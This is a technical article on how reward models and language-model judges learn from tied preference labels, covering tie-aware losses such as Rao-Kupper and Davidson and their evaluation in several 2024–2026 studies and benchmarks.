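A tie threshold works with the scores a judge already gives. To get better scores on tied pairs, a developer can include ties in the training data, but most don't. Some discard ties. In an account quoted by Chen and colleagues, Meta says that when training its Llama 3 models it kept pairs with a clearly better answer and discarded pairs with similar answers. Other developers give every pair a winner, as UltraFeedback-binarized does with the two de Valois answers.

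Both habits change the scores that a model learns. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* works out what happens when people must always pick a winner. It assumes that their real preferences follow the Rao-Kupper model and that anyone who would have called a tie flips a coin instead. Given unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model then learns a score difference $\hat d$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat d}} = P(\text{first}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}).$$

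The learned difference is always smaller than the true one. Under the same model, dropping the ties makes the learned difference larger than the true one. The table shows the difference the reward model learns when the true difference is 1.

| How common ties are | Coin flip on ties | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu = 1.8$ (even pairs tie 29% of the time) | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| $\nu = 5$ (even pairs tie 67% of the time) | 0.58 | 1.64 |

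Either way, though, the pairs stay in the same order, from closest to most lopsided. With a well-chosen tie threshold, the developer would therefore predict ties for the same pairs whichever scores they used, and would need tie labels only to set the threshold.

That result depends on unlimited data and a correct model. With limited data, labeling a tied pair by coin flip gives the reward model almost no information about whether the pair is close, and dropping the pair gives it none. A tie label is direct evidence that the two scores should be similar, so it could help the model learn which pairs are close.

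### How a tie loss works

The usual way to use tie labels is to replace the Bradley-Terry formula with one that includes ties. For a pair with a winner, the loss is minus the log of that answer's probability of winning, as before. For a tied pair, it is minus the log of the probability of a tie. With the Rao-Kupper formulas, this is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = \ln(1+\nu e^{-d}) + \ln(1+\nu e^{d}) - \ln(\nu^2-1),$$

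where $d$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. The slope of this loss simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{tie}}}{\partial d} = P(\text{first}) - P(\text{second}).$$

Training moves $d$, the first answer's score minus the second's, against the slope of the loss. The slope is positive when the first answer scores higher, so training lowers $d$, and it is negative when the second scores higher, so training raises $d$. When the scores are equal, the slope is zero and the pair has no effect. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with the first answer of the same pair labeled the winner has a slope of −0.5 at equal scores, so it pushes the scores apart.

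The Davidson slope is half the difference between the two win probabilities. At a score difference of 3, with the values of $\nu$ compared earlier, the slope is 0.89 for Rao-Kupper ($\nu = 1.8$) and 0.39 for Davidson ($\nu = 0.8$), so when a tie has scores this far apart, Rao-Kupper pulls them together more than twice as strongly.

The new formulas also change how the model learns from decisive labels. At equal scores, the loss on a win has a slope of −0.64 under Rao-Kupper with $\nu = 1.8$, compared with −0.5 under Bradley-Terry. Decisive pairs therefore push scores apart more strongly even if the data contain no ties, so an improvement from a tie-aware loss may not come from the tie labels.

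### The 2024 proposals

Three papers from 2024 proposed losses of this kind for language models. Two adapted direct preference optimization, which uses the chat model as its own reward model. An answer's score is $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the model's current probability of giving the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers.

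Chen and colleagues put the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas into this method and trained translation and summarisation models. They identified translation ties from automatic quality scores, as in their comparison of the two tie rules. For summarisation, they treated the pair of summaries that an already trained model scored most similarly as a tie.

Adding these ties to ordinary direct preference optimization, with one answer listed as the winner, made the results worse at nearly every setting, but adding them as ties with either of the new losses did not. The ties also kept the model closer to its starting point, which makes sense because a tied pair is no reason to change the relative probability of the two answers.

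*TODO*, by Guo and colleagues, uses the Rao-Kupper loss on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0 to 30% were ties (pairs with equal GPT-4 quality scores). The resulting models picked winners more accurately than models trained with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), on 1,500 held-out pairs and on RewardBench. Neither test set contained ties, so the results don't show whether the models could recognise one. The method also beat DPO when the training data contained no ties, which suggests that at least part of its advantage comes from the loss pushing harder on decisive pairs.

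*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* used open language models to add tie labels to an existing dataset. Fine-tuning with the tie-aware loss beat fine-tuning with the ordinary loss on these data. The paper lists the lack of human-labelled ties as its main limitation.

This is reasonable evidence that a developer shouldn't invent winners for tied pairs, but weak evidence about predicting when people will call a tie, because none of the three trained or tested on ties labeled by people.

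### Video rewards

*Reward Lightning*, from July 2026, applies a Rao-Kupper loss to a reward model for generated video. It derives ties from the ratings of five professional annotators, who scored videos from 1 to 3 on prompt match, motion and visual quality. The first two scores count double, and a pair is a tie if the weighted totals differ by at most 1. Two videos that differ by one point in visual quality alone are therefore tied, but a one-point difference in motion alone produces a winner.

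The paper sets $\nu$ to 5, so the model assigns a two-thirds probability to a tie between two equally good videos. On VideoGen-RewardBench, a set of human comparisons between generated videos, the model's accuracy was 72.2% with ties included and 86.6% without them. The best earlier model in the comparison, VideoAlign, scored 61.3% and 73.6%.

The lead is 11 points with ties and 13 points without, so the new model is clearly better at picking winners but may be no better at predicting ties. On a second benchmark, GenAI-Bench, the lead over VideoAlign is 10 points with ties and 6 without, which suggests the new model may be better at ties too. But the tie-aware loss came from the same paper as VideoAlign, so this isn't a comparison of training with and without the loss.

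The paper's ablations also don't show whether training on tie labels helps, because none of them removes the tie term. They vary the training data, the part of the network that produces the score, and a cap on the score differences of easy pairs. Removing the cap lowered accuracy by 10 points, almost as much as the model's whole lead over VideoAlign. The appendix describes the tie term, but the formula for the overall training objective doesn't include it.

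### Training a judge to answer "tie"

A developer can train a language-model judge to predict ties without a special loss by treating "tie" as one of three possible answers. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMAdBench*, using human comparisons of where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer.

In one example, a user asks about the advantages of the Booking app. Two versions of the response give the same answer and advertise Expedia, one after the first sentence and the other at the end. People chose one version or a tie on each of six questions, including which version reads more smoothly, which makes the advertisement more visible and which they prefer overall. There were 258 conversations, each with six pairs of advertisement positions, and the advertisements were tested with and without a "Sponsored" label, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

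Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted these judgments without examples. Their three-way accuracy was 44 to 48% when the advertisement had a label and 46 to 50% when it didn't. All eight were instructed to choose a tie whenever they were uncertain, but GPT-5.4 still predicted ties for only 2 to 3% of comparisons.

Ai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 80% of the conversations. They used ordinary direct preference optimization, with the verdicts as the responses. If a person had called a tie, the chosen response was "Tie" and the rejected ones were "A" and "B". On the remaining conversations, the model's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.5% with the "Sponsored" label and from 36.5% to 55.8% without it. Both results were better than those of all eight frontier models.

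The published recall figures imply that ties made up about 20% of the test judgments with the label and 17% without it.

| Points of accuracy gained on pairs where people chose | With "Sponsored" label | Without label |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | +11.6 | +15.5 |
| Version B | −4.3 | −1.4 |
| Tie | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| Total | +10.3 | +19.2 |

Ties account for a little over a quarter of the gain in each case. Most of the gain came from correcting the untrained model's bias toward answering "B", which had limited its recall to 12 to 20% on pairs where people chose A.

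Without the label, the trained model found 52.5% of human ties and GPT-5.4 found 3.3%. On pairs with a winner, the trained model was right 56% of the time and GPT-5.4 60%. The trained model's entire 5.4-point lead over GPT-5.4 therefore comes from ties. With the label, its tie recall was only 20.5%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro (26.5%), Grok 4.1 (22.4%) and Llama 4 Maverick (28.4%).

Ai and colleagues don't report how often the trained model predicted ties, so its tie precision is unknown. Without the label, the model predicted ties on at most 45% of the comparisons, even if every mistake on a pair with a winner was a false tie. Its recall of 52.5% is higher than that, so its tie predictions were better than random. With the label, the upper limit is 37% and recall is only 20.5%, so these figures don't show whether its tie predictions were better than random.

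Part of this skill may be knowing which question produces ties. One of the six questions asks which version better preserves the usefulness of the original answer, and the original answer is the same in both. Without the label, Gemini called ties on 91% of these comparisons and on 2 to 7% of the others. Its accuracy and recall suggest that people called ties on about 35 to 40% of these comparisons and much less often on the others. A judge that always answered "tie" to this question and never to the others would find more than a third of all human ties without reading either version. If it also answered "tie" at random on about a quarter of the other comparisons, its recall would match the trained model's 52.5%.

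The trained model had also seen thousands of labels from this study, so it could learn how often people called ties on each question. This information has little to do with judging answers, but it gave the trained model an advantage over the frontier models, which had no examples. In PersonaJudge, a few examples in the prompt were enough to make models call many more ties. A fairer test would give GPT-5.4 the same information, or at least a tie threshold for each question.

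### Are majority labels easier to predict?

The labels in LLMAdBench are single judgments, and a second person might have disagreed with many of them. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used majority labels instead. Listeners heard a recording in English and two versions of it in Japanese, then compared the versions on voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio defects. Three native Japanese speakers judged most pairs. If two agreed on a quality, their choice became the label. If all three differed, that quality went unscored for the pair.

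Majority labels should be easier to predict. If each listener has a probability $q$ of calling a tie, at least two of three do so with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. A 90% chance that one listener calls a tie becomes a 97% chance that the majority does, 70% becomes 78%, and 30% falls to 22%. Leaving out three-way splits also removes some of the hardest cases. If a pair has a 40% chance of a tie and each side is equally likely to be preferred, the three listeners all give different labels 22% of the time.

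The results on winners fit this. For the overall verdict, which didn't allow ties, a trained judge was right on 82% of the pairs where listeners were unanimous or nearly so, and on 52% of the pairs where they were more divided. Huo and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for ties.

Huo and colleagues do give a human reference for tie recall. When the majority called a tie, a randomly chosen listener from the panel had also called one 86% of the time. This is far above the 40% for pairs of Casu and colleagues' annotators, but the two figures measure different things. The chosen listener's own vote counted toward the majority, so with three listeners the figure can't fall below 67%. Huo and colleagues call their 86% figure "mildly optimistic".

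It may be more than mildly optimistic. If three listeners call ties completely at random, each with probability $q$, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{2-q}{3-2q}.$$

That figure is 76% at a tie rate of 55%, about the average in this study, and 90% at 88%, the rate for audio defects. So an 86% reference is compatible with fairly weak agreement about which pairs are ties. A judge with a tie recall of 60% on these labels might therefore be closer to an independent listener than the reference suggests.

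### Better tie rates, unknown tie recall

Huo and colleagues had too few human labels to train a judge on them directly. They used 315 labelled pairs to find acoustic measurements that predicted listeners' choices, such as the similarity of the speaker's voice to the original. They converted each measurement into probabilities for the three labels and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the audio with these probabilities as hints. Gemini then labelled more than 10,000 new pairs, which they used to train a much smaller model.

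The table shows how often each judge called ties on the test pairs. The human column counts majority labels.

| Quality | People | Gemini | Gemini with hints | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 52% | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| Emotion | 25% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Timing | 40% | 7% | 13% | 5% |
| Pronunciation | 70% | 21% | 47% | 73% |
| Audio defects | 88% | 57% | 65% | 88% |
| Average | 55% | 20% | 29% | 41% |

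On average, the hints and then the training each brought the tie rate closer to the human rate. But Huo and colleagues warn that a matching rate doesn't mean the ties fall on the right pairs. On audio defects, calling ties at random at the trained judge's rate would already give a tie recall of 88%.

The low rates are more informative because they limit the trained judge's tie recall to about 17% on emotion and 12% on timing. On timing, training made the judge call fewer ties than Gemini did with hints.

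Huo and colleagues don't report tie recall for any judge. Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Gemini scored 42% without hints and 49% with them, and the trained judges reached about 52%. A panel member scored against the majority gets 79%, with the same built-in advantage as before. The judges therefore got better at matching labels on the individual qualities, and some of that improvement probably came from ties.

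Huo and colleagues took a judge that had already learned from data with ties and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with no reward for verdicts on qualities labeled as ties. The judge was rewarded for naming the correct overall winner and, if it did, for correct verdicts on the qualities where the label named a winner. Macro-F1 on the qualities fell from 52% to 48%, while accuracy on the overall winner rose by 2 points.

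Rewarding only the overall verdict also gave no reward for ties, yet it left macro-F1 at 53%. The damage therefore seems to come from rewarding winners on the individual qualities while ignoring ties there, since a judge then loses no reward by naming a winner on a tied quality. The same reward did not harm a judge that had started from a different kind of training, so the damage isn't inevitable.

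On new data, trained judges can also fail to beat the strategy of always answering "tie". On VOX-DUB, a public benchmark for dubbed speech, 80% of the labels for voice were ties, and that strategy gave a macro-F1 of 29.5%. Gemini scored 26.1% and the three trained judges scored 20 to 29%. Individual listeners, scored against the majority of the other listeners, reached 50%, so people could tell apart some pairs that the judges couldn't reliably distinguish.

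### Equally correct answers

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2, a benchmark from June 2025, consists of the rainbow question and the other prompts with several correct answers that Malik and colleagues wrote. It tests a different skill by checking whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one and whether the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers.

Suppose a reward model gives red 2.0, green 1.4 and brown 0.5. The correct answers, red and green, are 0.6 apart, and green is 0.9 above brown, the wrong answer, so the model passes both checks. If brown scored 1.0 instead, green would be only 0.4 above it. The model would still rank the answers correctly but fail the second check.

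The second check matters when developers use the scores to train a chat model. If red scored far above green, training would push the chat model to answer "red" every time. Malik and colleagues want training to push the model more strongly towards correct answers than towards one particular correct answer.

The leading models in the 2025 results scored between 67% and 91% on this subset. LMUnit, a language-model judge built on Llama 3.1 70B, scored highest. Skywork-Reward-V2, which led the benchmark overall, scored 81%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

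These figures don't measure tie recall, because nobody asked people whether they preferred "red" or "green", and the models never had to predict ties. The test also depends only on relative gaps, so multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would not change its result. But that would widen the gap between red and green from 0.6 to 6 points, which under a tie threshold of 1 would change the prediction from a tie to a win for red.

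A reward model doesn't need tie labels to do well on this test, either. Malik and colleagues trained a 70B reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and it scored 88%. Learning to separate right answers from wrong ones was apparently enough to keep the right answers' scores fairly close together. Human ties also include pairs where both answers are correct but one is clearer, longer or better organised. To predict those ties, a reward model has to learn how large a difference people will overlook.
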